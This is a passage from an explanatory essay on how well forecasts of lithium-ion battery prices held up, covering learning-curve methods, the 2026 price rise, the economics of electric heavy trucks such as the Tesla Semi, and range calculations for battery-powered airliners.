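Other forecasters expected much faster progress. In July 2010 the Department of Energy predicted that prices would fall from $1,000 in 2009 to $300 in 2015 and $100 in 2030, according to Automotive Fleet's *Obama Predicts Electric Car Battery Prices Will Drop 70 Percent* (2010). It expected the Volt's battery to cost $4,000 by 2015. The consulting firm Pike Research predicted $470 by 2015, according to Inside Climate News' *2010 Will Not Be the Year of the Electric Car, Consultants Say*. The committee's appendix lists several more forecasts, including those from Argonne and the consultancy McKinsey. Two members of California's 2000 panel now disagreed. Anderman expected about $600 even with higher production, while Kalhammer and his co-authors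 expected $350 to $400.

| Forecaster | Year or volume of production | Price per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, probable | 2015 | about $655 |
| Anderman (2007) | higher production | about $600 |
| Pike Research | 2015 | $470 |
| McKinsey, with aggressive cost cutting | 2015 | $420 |
| Kalhammer and co-authors (2007) | 100,000 to 200,000 packs a year | $350–400 |
| Electric Power Research Institute | 100,000 packs a year or more | $250–400 |
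| Department of Energy, for the Volt | 2015 | $250 |
| Argonne, for a 40-mile hybrid | 100,000 packs a year | $200 |
| Actual average, in 2010 dollars | 2015 | about $320 |

(The committee's figure for 2015 comes from the 25% reduction it expected by then.)

The government's prediction that prices would fall 70% in about five years was the most optimistic of the dated forecasts, and it was very nearly right. BloombergNEF's average price fell 68% after inflation from 2010 to 2015. The timing was partly lucky, since the average had fallen only 50% by 2014. The department also had an obvious reason to be optimistic, because it was paying for half of the battery factory where President Obama announced the forecast.

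The committee's method left little room for ordinary improvement. It allowed for modest gains from known technology and set aside breakthroughs as unpredictable. But several modest gains can add up to a large one. Increasing the usable share of a battery from 50% to 80% cuts the price per usable kWh by 37.5%. Johnson Controls, one of the developers the department funded, got 25% more capacity from its cells through many small changes, such as a slightly higher voltage and a larger coated area. If a cell costs the same to make, that saves another 20%. Howell cites studies from 2009 that put the saving from making 100,000 packs a year instead of 10,000 at 30 to 40%. Assuming these savings are independent, together they give:

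remaining price = 0.625 × 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.325

That is a reduction of about two-thirds without a breakthrough. The committee forecast a total reduction of 36% by 2020, about what Howell's sources expected from the larger factory alone.

The better forecasts for 2015 mostly came from people who estimated what the designs then in development would cost in mass production. This method works well for five or six years ahead, because developers already have the relevant improvements. It is less reliable over longer periods, as the California panel's estimates showed. Even the optimistic forecasts for 2030 were too high. The average price, adjusted for inflation, fell below the department's $100 by 2024. BloombergNEF predicted $150 for 2030 when it published its 2012 survey, according to Gardner Business Media's *EV Battery Costs Drop 14%*, and prices reached that level in 2019.

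The Department of Energy was also wrong about how batteries would become cheap. In 2012 it set targets for 2022 of $125 per usable kWh and 250 Wh/kg for a whole pack, and its modelling suggested that reaching them would take a silicon-alloy or lithium-metal anode. The department's *Electric Vehicle Battery Pack Costs for a Light-Duty Vehicle in 2023* (2024) puts the cost at $139 per usable kWh in 2023, which is below the target after adjusting for inflation. Most packs that year still had graphite anodes and stored far less than 250 Wh/kg.

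## Forecasting from learning curves, and where they miss

In 2009 a National Research Council committee examined lithium-ion batteries in detail and forecast that packs would become 4.4% cheaper each year. Someone who knew nothing about batteries could have made a better or worse forecast by extending the past price trend, depending on which years they used.

The trends below are for cell prices. In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2020) measured the longest trend and cited the two shorter ones from earlier work. Each forecast starts from the committee's own 2010 price of $875 per kWh.

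| Basis of forecast | Fall per year | Pack price in 2020 (2010 dollars per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's judgement | 4.4% | $560 |
| Trend of 2002–2005 | 5.4% | about $500 |
| Trend of 1998–2005 | 9.9% | about $310 |
| Trend of 1992–2016 | 13% | about $215 |
| Actual average, adjusted to a small hybrid pack | 15% | about $175 |

The longest trend does far better than the committee, but nobody could have calculated it in 2009 because it includes data from seven later years. A simple trend would still have beaten the committee if the forecaster had trusted the long record over the recent slowdown. Extending only the most recent years would have produced a forecast almost as wrong as the committee's.

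### Why published learning rates disagree

Ziegler and Trancik collected 90 data series on lithium-ion prices, sales, patents and performance, tracing each as far as they could to its original source. Adjusted for inflation, the price of a cell fell by about 97% between 1991 and 2018. From 1992 to 2016 it fell by 13% a year, or by 20% for each doubling of the cumulative number of cells sold. For cylindrical cells alone, the price fell by 24% per doubling.

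Price per kWh leaves out other improvements. The best cells stored about 200 watt-hours per litre in 1991 and over 700 in 2018. When Ziegler and Trancik counted energy density as well as capacity, the learning rate rose from 20% to 27%. They gave the two equal weight because they lacked data on what buyers wanted. Counting specific energy (energy per kilogram) instead of energy density raised the rate slightly less. The higher rate applies better to phones, where space is scarce, than to stationary batteries.

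Earlier studies had reported learning rates from 14% to 30%. When Ziegler and Trancik extrapolated those studies' price series over time, the projected date for cells to reach $75 per kWh ranged from 2009 to 2027, and the date for $20 ranged from 2015 to 2042. The $75 target is in 2018 dollars, which is roughly $95 today. Cells for battery-electric cars averaged $78 in 2026, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026), so their price is now below the target.

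Much of the disagreement came from the choice of years. Ziegler and Trancik calculated a learning rate for every period of seven years or more between 1991 and 2016, and nearly all the published rates fell within the range of their results. Some earlier studies had also ignored inflation, or compared the price of cylindrical cells with sales of all cell types.

When estimates of the learning rate range from 14% to 30%, the error in projected prices compounds with each doubling of cumulative output. A cell that costs $100 per kWh would fall to $86 after one doubling at the low rate and to $70 at the high rate. After n doublings, the two projections differ by a factor of (0.86 / 0.70)^n.

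| Doublings | Cumulative output | Price at 14% | Price at 20% | Price at 30% | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | $86 | $80 | $70 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 8 times | $64 | $51 | $34 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 32 times | $47 | $33 | $17 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | $22 | $11 | $3 | 7.8 |

To halve the price, cumulative output must grow 24-fold at the low rate but less than fourfold at the high one. That gap could decide whether a government's plan to subsidise the early, expensive units is hopeless or cheap. The forecaster also has to predict output, which adds another source of error. Even the right learning rate may not produce an accurate forecast. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, found that projections with the same learning rate can differ materially. They depend, for example, on how far experience with one design or in one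 region lowers costs in others.

### Testing trend forecasts on many technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend forecasts on 53 technologies, mostly chemicals but also others including transistors, solar panels and beer. For every possible starting date in the past, they calculated the average yearly change in price over the previous five years, extended that trend by up to 20 years, and compared the result with actual prices. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

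They treated each price as a random walk with a trend, in which every year brings the usual percentage fall plus a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so forecasts get worse with distance. In the simplest version:

typical error = K × √(T + T²/m)

Here the error is in the logarithm of the price, K is the typical size of a yearly shock, T is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used. The T term accounts for accumulated shocks, and the T²/m term accounts for the risk of having measured the trend wrongly. Actual squared errors were about twice what this formula predicts, because good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond adjusted for that, and the corrected formula fitted well. Errors also shrank when they used up to 16 years of past changes instead of five, which supports using the longer record.

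The resulting ranges are very wide. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. The corrected formula gives a central forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.20. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The same method gives a rough forecast for batteries from 2010. Suppose the forecaster had 18 years of data and knew the 13% trend, and that battery prices fluctuated as much as Farmer and Lafond found typical for technologies improving at that speed. The central forecast for 2020 is then a fall of 75%, with a 95% range from 6% to 93%. Both the actual fall of 89% and the committee's forecast of 36% are inside that range. The method would have given about one chance in 13 of a price at least as high as the committee expected, which would have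 been a useful warning to anyone planning a factory.

Farmer and Lafond based their forecasts on time alone, a method often called Moore's law after the steady progress of computer chips. Adding data on output seems to help little. They report that Nagy and colleagues tested Moore's law and Wright's law, which is based on output, on nearly the same data in 2013, and that the two roughly tied for first place. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's price forecast is too high or too low, the other's nearly always errs in the same direction and by a similar amount.

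### Models against experts

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took six energy technologies for which researchers had recorded experts' forecasts, used trend models to make forecasts from various past years, and checked both against costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer, and their ranges were more likely to include the actual cost. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, despite their worse record.

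Every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. That is evidence against a general rule that trends are too optimistic, but it comes from a small sample. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, cautioned in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by the climate research centre CMCC, that they had studied one period and a group of related technologies. At horizons of more than about a decade, progress in Farmer and Lafond's broader sample was slightly slower than the trend predicted.

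Experts may also avoid predicting steep cost declines for social reasons. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years. Battery pack prices fell by more than that in the decade to 2020. But experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

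Trend forecasts now support some large decisions. Way and colleagues (2022) used them in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* to compare the cost of three futures for the world's energy system. They concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even before counting climate damage.

### What made batteries cheaper

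The data behind battery learning curves fit the explanation that making more batteries makes them cheaper, but they fit other explanations too. Research might have lowered prices whatever the level of output, or falling prices might have attracted more buyers and so raised output. Ziegler and Trancik found that price tracked time, cumulative sales and cumulative patents about equally well. The fit was slightly better for patents, with price falling 40% for each doubling of the cumulative number. All three measures only ever increase, so they are bound to move together.

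If cumulative output grows by a constant percentage each year, the two laws predict the same prices. A fall of 13% a year equals a learning rate of 20% when output grows by about 54% a year, and no statistical test on such data can separate them. But a rule like California's, which forces carmakers to sell electric cars, makes batteries cheaper sooner only if output drives prices down. If prices fall with time regardless of output, a government can wait for them to fall.

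In *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?*, Yao, Benson and Chueh (2024) went further by analysing battery materials individually. They separated each material's price per kilogram from the kilograms needed per kWh, and fitted a learning rate to each material's processing costs. Each rate was lower than the average of about 21% that earlier studies had found for whole cells. They attribute the rest of the fall in battery costs to better cell designs and electrode materials, which sharply reduced the material needed per kWh.

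This is a more plausible account than learning by doing alone because it allows for both factory experience and research, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. Yao and colleagues assumed that material prices fall with output and that designs improve with time, but some of the better designs surely came from companies that could afford research because they were selling so many batteries. Ziegler and Trancik found that the price of cylindrical cells followed output more closely than the price of all cells did, while the price of all cells followed time more closely. They suggest that scale lowers the cost of a particular design, while switching between designs keeps the whole technology improving.

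### Technologies that do not learn

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their prices showed no statistically significant fall. These included crude oil, gasoline, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. After inflation, coal costs about as much as it did in 1890, and nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive over the period they examined.

Dropping these technologies was reasonable for a study of technologies that improve, but it makes trend forecasting look safer than it is. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at each complete price history, which a real forecaster can't do. They collected data mainly based on availability, and a product that fails early leaves few prices to collect. The tests therefore show how well trends predict the cost of technologies that kept improving, but provide much less evidence about whether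 a new technology will improve.

Experts may be more useful for that question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each project needs them customised, rather than to predict future costs. They converted the ratings into ranges of learning rates, using the record of other technologies. In a check against solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with actual costs. That is a good result, although all three technologies already had long histories by the time of the check.

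### Material price floors

A learning curve for price falls towards zero if extended far enough, but nobody can sell a battery for long at less than the cost of its raw materials. Yao and colleagues therefore set a price floor in their model by adding up the market price of the minerals in each component. In the model, only the processing cost above that floor falls with experience. The kilograms of material needed per kWh also fall, but towards an engineering limit.

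Yao and colleagues projected that LFP cells would cost $51 per kWh by 2030, in 2023 dollars, with lithium at just under $22,000 a tonne, and $45 with lithium at about $10,500. An ordinary learning curve, with the historical average rate and no cost floor, fell nearly to the cost of the minerals by 2050. That would leave almost nothing to pay for factories, energy or staff, and they reasonably said it might be "unrealistic and overly optimistic".

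This kind of floor is firmer than the one California's panel calculated in 2000, which included material suppliers' processing costs. Minerals can become cheaper too, but not because battery makers gain experience with them. But the floor applies only to a particular battery design. Sodium-ion cells could eliminate the cost of lithium, as LFP cells eliminated the cost of nickel and cobalt.

The forecast for LFP already looks too cautious. LFP cells averaged $58 in 2026, or roughly $53 in 2023 dollars, so after three years they were within a few dollars of the price projected for 2030. Yao and colleagues had warned that their estimate was conservative because it left out silicon anodes and other new designs. They also tested sodium-ion in more than 6,000 scenarios and found several in which it might compete with cheap lithium-ion in the early 2030s if developers made substantial progress.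 Sodium-ion cells in China cost $80 in 2026, 38% more than LFP, according to Joule Post. Sodium is cheap, but the cells have so far remained more expensive, partly because they store less energy and so need more of everything else per kWh.

### The price rise of 2026

In December 2025, BloombergNEF forecast that the average pack price would fall 3% in 2026, to $105 per kWh. EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) attributes the expected fall to a surplus of Chinese factories and the spread of LFP. The survey published on 1 December 2026 found that the price had instead risen 5%, to $117. Part of the gap is due to inflation. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111, whereas BloombergNEF originally published $108, so the forecast was probably equivalent to about $108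 in 2026 dollars, which is about 8% too low.

Grid storage contributed more to the increase than cars did. Prices rose by 23%, to $89, for grid storage battery racks, but by only 2%, to $104, for battery-electric car packs. BloombergNEF's *Energy Storage Growth Surge Goes Global* (2026) expected new storage installations to grow by 45% in 2026. Chinese demand in particular was higher than expected, which made LFP cells scarce just as materials became more expensive. *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes* (Xiao, 2026) reported a new wave of increases in September.

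Governments added to the cost. Lu Ruyi (陆如翊, 2026) reports in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that China cut its tax rebate on battery exports from 9% to 6% in April 2026 and will end it in January 2027. China also introduced a 2% consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries in September 2026, which will rise to 4% a year later. In North America, tariffs and the expense of local production raised the average pack price by 16%, to $145. In Europe, competition and Chinese imports lowered it by 4%, to $130.

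A learning curve includes none of these things, and one year of rising prices is weak evidence against it. If battery prices fluctuate as much as Farmer and Lafond found typical for a technology that improves by 13% a year, they should rise in about one year out of seven. They have risen twice in the 16 years since 2010, which is about what this rate implies. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027. The price of lithium carbonate has already dropped from about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000, and an executive at the Chinese company Envision told Yicai that this alone could make storage systems over 15% cheaper.

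The slowdown since 2021 matters more than the rise. After inflation, pack prices have fallen only about 6% a year over those five years, compared with 19% a year in the previous decade. Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's research on battery supply, told Kothari that she expects prices to fall more gradually as the industry matures.

Wright's law predicts such a slowdown even if the learning rate stays the same, because cumulative output can double every year or two in a small industry but takes longer in a large one. At a learning rate of 20%, prices fall by 13% a year when cumulative output grows by 54% a year, and by 7% when it grows by 25%. Moore's law doesn't predict a slowdown, so the coming years may finally help to show which law fits better. Mineral costs could also be slowing the fall in prices. But five years is a short period, and by Farmer and Lafond's method a slowdown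 of this size is well within the normal range.

### Cheap is not the same as capable

A cost curve alone does not show how well a technology can perform. Even if lead-acid batteries were free, the car in the weight formula could not travel 300 km on them. A limit on performance also does not set a minimum price, which is why the 2009 committee could be nearly right about specific energy and badly wrong about cost.

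A figure that combines price and performance, such as the 27% learning rate, can hide this difference because it can keep improving as cells get cheaper, even after they have stopped getting more compact. Forecasting range requires a separate forecast of specific energy. Extending that trend is riskier because the chemistry of each pair of electrodes limits how high specific energy can go.

The best cells stored about 80 Wh/kg in 1991 and just over 250 Wh/kg in 2018, a gain of about 4.3% a year. If that trend had continued, they would store about 350 Wh/kg in 2026, but the latest nickel-based cells on the market store up to 265 Wh/kg. The same trend would pass 470 Wh/kg, the hard limit for cells with a nickel-rich cathode and a graphite anode, by about 2033.

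## Heavy trucks and airliners: the weight argument in harder cases

Weight is a more serious objection to electric trucks and airliners than it was to electric cars. A carmaker that wants more range can fit a heavier battery, but a truck loaded to the legal weight limit must give up a kilogram of cargo for every kilogram of battery added. An aircraft faces the same trade-off and must also keep its battery aloft.

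In 2017 Tesla unveiled the Semi, an electric tractor for Class 8, the heaviest class of American truck. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised a range of 500 miles (800 km), a price of $150,000 and production in 2019, according to Fleet Maintenance's *Tesla Semi 'performed well' in pilot, ABF Freight says*. In 2018 the electric truck made by Daimler, the world's biggest truckmaker, could go 200 km at most. When reporters asked about Tesla's promises that year, Martin Daum, Daimler's head of trucks, said that if Tesla delivered, Daimler would buy two Semis, one to take apart and one to test, but that for now "the same laws of physics apply" in Germany and California, SupplyChainBrain reports.

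Daum was talking about current batteries and a delivery date one year away, though his phrase suggests a hard limit. Others had published the calculation behind such doubts.

### The case against the electric truck

The most detailed version came from two battery researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Sripad and Viswanathan (2017), in *Performance Metrics Required of Next-Generation Batteries to Make a Practical Electric Semi Truck*. They set the truck's total weight at about the American legal limit, 36,000 kg, and added up what the battery must supply. With their average drag and tyre values and an average speed of about 43 mph, their equation gives:

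| Where the energy goes | kWh per mile |
|---|---|
| Rolling resistance of the tyres | 1.17 |
| Air drag | 0.80 |
| Braking and speeding up again | 0.32 |
| Climbing hills | 0.28 |
| Total | 2.57 |

Sripad and Viswanathan also varied the inputs and found that the truck would use a mean of 2.6 kWh per mile, or about 1,560 kWh for a 600-mile trip. With spare capacity, the pack would need to hold 2,000 kWh. Their cells stored 243 Wh/kg, but they assumed that cells made up only 48% of the pack's weight, so the pack weighed about 16,000 kg. The truck could then carry about 11,000 kg of cargo, less than the average load of 14,500 kg. The pack could cost as much as $400,000, while a whole diesel truck cost $120,000. With a 900-mile range, the truck could carry no meaningful cargo. They concluded that current lithium-ion batteries "would not be technically feasible solutions" for the ranges and loads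 the industry needed.

Much of this conclusion depends on the 600-mile requirement. Scaled to 500 miles, the same calculation gives a pack of about 13,300 kg and leaves about 13,700 kg for cargo, only slightly less than an average load. So even this pessimistic model did not rule out the truck Tesla announced a few months later, except on cost.

Other experts got very different answers. In *Tesla electric truck*, the engineer David Cebon (2017) estimated that the battery would take up 25% to 60% of the available payload, so an operator might need four electric trucks to replace three diesels. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's semi-truck battery could cost $70,000, weigh 3 tons*, the battery scientist Gerbrand Ceder thought Tesla's numbers seemed to work out, but he assumed the truck would use only 1 kWh per mile.

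Sripad and Viswanathan revised their view in April 2018, in *Quantifying the Economic Case for Electric Semi-Trucks*. They assumed a more streamlined truck, with a drag coefficient of 0.40 instead of 0.63. It used 2.05 kWh per mile and needed about 1,000 kWh for 500 miles. If it cost $50,000 more than a diesel truck, savings on fuel and repairs would repay the difference in about three years. They now saw an "undeniable economic case", although they left out any income lost to lower payload. The drag assumption mattered more to this conclusion than any change in battery chemistry, since the old coefficient raised the payback period to more than eight years.

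| Estimate for a 500-mile truck | Battery (kWh) | Battery weight (kg) | Battery cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceder, 2017 | 500 | about 2,700 | $70,000 |
| Sripad and Viswanathan, 2017 (scaled from 600 miles) | 1,670 | 13,300 | $317,000 |
| Cebon, 2017 | 1,300 | 5,200–13,000 | $130,000 |
| Sripad and Viswanathan, 2018 | 1,000 | – | $125,000 or less |
| Tesla Semi, 2026 | 822 | about 5,100 | about $85,000–120,000 |

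(The last row assumes 160 Wh/kg and the average 2026 prices for electric-car packs worldwide and for all packs in North America. Tesla's real cost and battery weight may differ.)

Microsoft's co-founder later made the strongest claim. In *Bill Gates: How we'll move around in a clean, green future*, Gates (2020) wrote that even with big breakthroughs in batteries, electric vehicles "will probably never be a practical solution for things like 18-wheelers". He listed cargo ships and passenger jets as well. His reason was the same weight spiral that limits the range of cars. But a truck loaded to the legal limit weighs 36,000 kg however big its battery is, so a bigger battery doesn't raise its energy use per mile. The extra battery weight instead reduces how much cargo the truck can carry, and how much an operator can give up depends on the freight. Many trucks fill up with light goods long before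 they reach the weight limit.

### What the trucks turned out to do

The Semi uses much less energy than the 2017 model predicted. Three of PepsiCo's Semis averaged 1.78 kWh per mile over 27,606 miles in a study by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a US government research centre (Kotz, Fakhimi and colleagues, 2024, *Estimating Electrification Potential for Class 8 Regional-Haul Trucks*). The logistics company DHL measured 1.72 over 3,000 miles (*Creating a more sustainable fleet*). The freight company ArcBest measured 1.55 over 4,494 miles (Transport Topics, *Tesla Semi Generally Matches ArcBest’s Diesels, Pilot Finds*). Lighter loads probably helped lower ArcBest's figure. A trucking analyst says in CCJ's *ABF Freight* that the industry had long expected an average of about 2.0.

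Most of the difference comes from the truck and the road. Lowering the drag coefficient to 0.40 and the rolling resistance by a fifth in the 2017 equation reduces the total from 2.57 to about 2.0 kWh per mile. Leaving out the hills as well reduces it to about 1.75. Sripad and Viswanathan had included a similar optimistic case, with a mean of 1.9, but they based their main conclusion on the average truck of the time.

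According to Tesla's product page, *Semi*, the long-range Semi's tractor weighs 23,000 pounds (10,400 kg) with its battery. That is less than the 2017 model implies for a 500-mile battery alone. If the pack stores 160 Wh/kg, the model overestimated the pack's weight by a factor of about 2.6. Energy use per mile accounts for a factor of 1.5, and spare capacity and energy per kilogram of pack account for about 1.3 each.

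The Semi loses roughly 4% to 10% of a diesel truck's maximum load, well below Cebon's minimum of 25%. American law allows electric trucks an extra 2,000 pounds, so the Semi can weigh 82,000 pounds fully loaded. With a trailer of about 14,000 pounds, it can carry about 45,000 pounds of cargo. A diesel tractor of 16,000 to 19,000 pounds could carry 47,000 to 50,000. In December 2022, when the first trucks appeared, Cebon added a note that he "wasn’t too far out", which is truer of his figure for the battery's cost than of his figure for payload.

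Whether the Semi meets the 500-mile promise depends on how strictly one reads it. *拖了近10年，特斯拉Semi终于量产！* (Yang Chen 杨宸, 2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site, gives the pack's capacity as 822 kWh. That is enough for 484 miles at Tesla's rated 1.7 kWh per mile, or 462 miles at PepsiCo's measured average. At the launch event, Tesla's director of Semi engineering said that the truck goes 500 real-world miles when loaded and that customers had validated this, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Tesla is beginning Semi electric truck deliveries* (2026). DHL's longest trip in its trial was 390 miles on one charge, at a total weight of 75,000 pounds. The promise was close to right, but a driver who relied on all 500 miles would have no margin for wind, cold or hills.

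Daimler also now makes an electric truck with two and a half times the range of the one Daum was presenting in 2018, although that is still well short of 500 miles. The Mercedes-Benz eActros 600, designed for long-distance haulage, has a 600 kWh battery and a range of 500 km, according to Fortune, and Amazon has ordered more than 200 of them. The IEA reports that the Chinese manufacturer Sany already offers a heavy electric truck with a manufacturer-rated range of more than 800 km.

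### Late and expensive

Daum was right about the date. Tesla delivered its first hand-built trucks to PepsiCo in late 2022 but didn't start volume production until September 2026 (Lambert 2026, *Tesla Semi finally enters volume production, 7 years behind schedule*). Tesla says it spent four of those years redesigning the truck for mass production. Its factory is meant to make 50,000 trucks a year, but Tesla has not said when it will reach that rate.

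The promised price of $150,000, about $200,000 in today's dollars, was also too optimistic. CCJ's *Tesla Semi enters production at Nevada Gigafactory* (2026) estimates the Semi's price at $260,000 to $290,000, which is 30% to 45% higher after inflation. Battery prices can't be the main reason, because the battery now costs no more than the optimists of 2018 expected. Electric trucks still cost two to three times as much to buy as diesel ones, according to the IEA, which is a serious obstacle for small operators even when an electric truck would save them money over its life.

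### Sales in China, Europe and the United States

Heavy electric trucks have quickly become ordinary products in China. They made up 13% of heavy-truck sales in 2024 and 28% in 2025. Liu Wenwen (刘文文, 2026), in *10月中国新能源重卡市场渗透率达57%*, reports transport ministry figures of 57% for October 2026 and 39.8% for the first ten months of that year. In May 2026 the government had set a target of 40% for 2030. These figures cover "new-energy" trucks, which include hydrogen and hybrid models. But Barnard (2026), in *China's Heavy Trucks Are Turning to Batteries*, reports that about 99% of those registered in September ran on batteries alone.

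| Market | Electric share of heavy-truck sales, 2025 | Latest share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 28% | 57% (October) |
| European Union | 1.9% | 2.3% (January–March) |
| United States | under 0.5% | – |

The European figures count all zero-emission trucks above 12 tonnes and come from ICCT's *European Heavy-Duty Vehicle Market Development Quarterly* (2026) and its edition for January–March 2026. The American share is an estimate. Americans bought 17,000 electric trucks in 2025, but over 95% were medium-sized, such as Amazon's delivery vans, which leaves fewer than 850 heavy ones. According to Tesla North's *First Tesla Semi Rolls Off New High-Volume Production Line* (2026), Tesla's planned 50,000 trucks a year would be nearly 20% of the North American Class 8 market, so the whole market is a little over 250,000 trucks a year.

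Physics can't explain the gap between these markets, since a kilogram of battery stores the same energy everywhere. China has cheaper batteries and trucks, subsidies of up to about $20,000 for replacing an old truck, and an estimated 70,000 public charging points for trucks. Some of the sales came from buyers rushing to use subsidies before they expired, as in December 2025. But the IEA finds that electric trucks in China already cost less than diesel ones over their lifetime, even when they drive 500 km a day. It expects the European Union to reach that point before 2030.

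Gates's forecast has fared badly. In September 2026, 64.5% of the tractor units sold in China, the vehicles that pull trailers, were new-energy models, according to EVs & Beyond's *Electric trucks pass half of China's heavy truck sales* (2026). They use ordinary lithium-ion batteries, though Gates thought even breakthroughs in batteries would not be enough. His claim about long-haul trucks is harder to judge, because many of China's electric trucks work short, predictable routes around ports, mines and steelworks.

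### How much depends on routes and charging

The average heavy electric truck on sale has a range of about 310 km, while long-haul drivers typically cover 400 to 1,000 km a day. So far, operators have dealt with this mostly by choosing suitable routes. DHL's first Semi, bought for its long range, runs about 100 miles a day and usually needs charging only once a week. Other operators swap empty batteries for full ones. About a fifth of the battery-electric heavy trucks registered in China in September 2026 were models built for swapping, though some of them recharge in the usual way.

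Kotz and colleagues tested how much charging could make up for limited range. They simulated a Semi with a 900 kWh battery on the recorded trips of 49 diesel trucks, which averaged 445 miles a day, with a maximum of 1,100. When the trucks could charge only during stops of 50 minutes or more, at 750 kW, 12.2% of them completed their work. When they could charge at every stop of five minutes or more, all of them did. The second case is an upper bound, since it would need a powerful charger almost everywhere a truck stops. Still, the truck and battery were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the added charging.

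Rules on drivers' hours also affect how much range a truck needs. European drivers must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel, or roughly 360 km, so a truck with a 500 km range can reach the break and recharge during it. American drivers can go eight hours before a compulsory 30-minute break, and may cover nearly 500 miles in that time. The Semi can regain up to 60% of its range in half an hour at a suitable charger. Tesla planned to have just over 30 truck charging stations by the end of 2026, so long-haul electric trucking in America depends for now on building many more.

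Cebon had warned about charging power in 2017, calculating that charging a truck in half an hour would take about 3 MW and that a warehouse charging 20 to 30 trucks at once would need as much power as a city the size of Cambridge. This objection has held up better than the one about weight. Tesla's chargers deliver up to 1.2 MW, and trucks that stay overnight can charge far more slowly, but 20 trucks charging at full speed would still draw 24 MW.

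### The range of a battery airliner

Gates's 2020 forecast also covered passenger jets, and for them it may well be right. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his 2021 book, gives the usual comparison that batteries weigh 35 times as much as jet fuel for the same energy. As with cars, this ratio alone can't show what is feasible, because an electric motor wastes much less energy than a jet engine. But replacing the engines saves a far larger share of a car's weight than of an airliner's. The two engines of an Airbus A320 make up only about 6% of its maximum take-off weight.

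The range of a battery aircraft follows from the forces on it. In level flight the wings must produce lift equal to the aircraft's weight, and the propellers must produce thrust equal to its drag. The lift-to-drag ratio says how many newtons of lift the aircraft gets for each newton of drag, so the thrust it needs is its weight divided by that ratio. Setting the energy in the battery equal to the work done over the flight gives:

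range = efficiency × lift-to-drag ratio × battery mass fraction × specific energy / g

Here efficiency is the share of the battery's energy that becomes useful thrust, the battery mass fraction is the battery's share of the aircraft's total weight, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². With an efficiency of 0.8, a lift-to-drag ratio of 18, a battery mass fraction of 0.35 and a pack that stores 250 Wh/kg (900,000 joules per kilogram):

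range = 0.8 × 18 × 0.35 × 900,000 / 9.81 = about 460 km

A pack of 500 Wh/kg would double this to about 920 km. The formula leaves out the climb, although the aircraft gets most of that energy back as distance when it descends. The formula also reflects a disadvantage of battery aircraft, which weigh the same at landing as at take-off, whereas a jet gets lighter as it burns fuel.

Reserves must come out of the 460 km. An airliner must generally carry enough energy to divert to another airport and then circle for about half an hour. If the other airport is 185 km away and the aircraft circles at 400 km/h, the reserve amounts to 385 km of flying, which leaves less than 80 km for the planned trip. Doubling the specific energy would raise the planned trip to about 540 km, seven times as far, while today's car packs, at about 160 Wh/kg, would not cover the reserve. Small changes in the inputs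 can therefore determine whether an aircraft is useful, which helps to explain why competent engineers disagree so sharply.

### Old airframes and new ones

Studies that start from existing aircraft reach pessimistic results. *Performance Analysis of Regional Electric Aircraft* (Mukhopadhaya and Graver, ICCT, 2022) found that a nine-seater would have a range of about 140 km if batteries of 250 Wh/kg replaced its fuel. Schäfer and colleagues (2019) found in *Nature Energy* that an electric aircraft the size of an A320 would need batteries of 800 Wh/kg to fly about 1,100 km, several times what any car battery pack stores per kilogram.

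Wolleswinkel, de Vries and colleagues (2024) challenged this approach in *A New Perspective on Battery-Electric Aviation*. They argued that the short ranges come from assumptions about the airframe, and that a large aircraft designed around its battery could fly much farther. A related design from the Dutch start-up Elysian, where some of them work, seats 90 people and is meant to fly 800 km with a 360 Wh/kg battery pack. It keeps the batteries in its long wings and carries a small fuel-burning generator for the reserves. This is clever because aircraft rarely use their reserves, and fuel weighs a small fraction of what batteries would for the same reserve.

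The formula shows how much the airframe matters. The figures below all use an efficiency of 0.8 and do not subtract reserves. The inputs are round numbers chosen to represent each approach, not values from the studies.

| Aircraft | Lift-to-drag ratio | Battery mass fraction | Range at 250 Wh/kg | Range at 360 Wh/kg | Range at 500 Wh/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing design with batteries added | 16 | 0.20 | 230 km | 340 km | 470 km |
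| Middle case, as above | 18 | 0.35 | 460 km | 670 km | 920 km |
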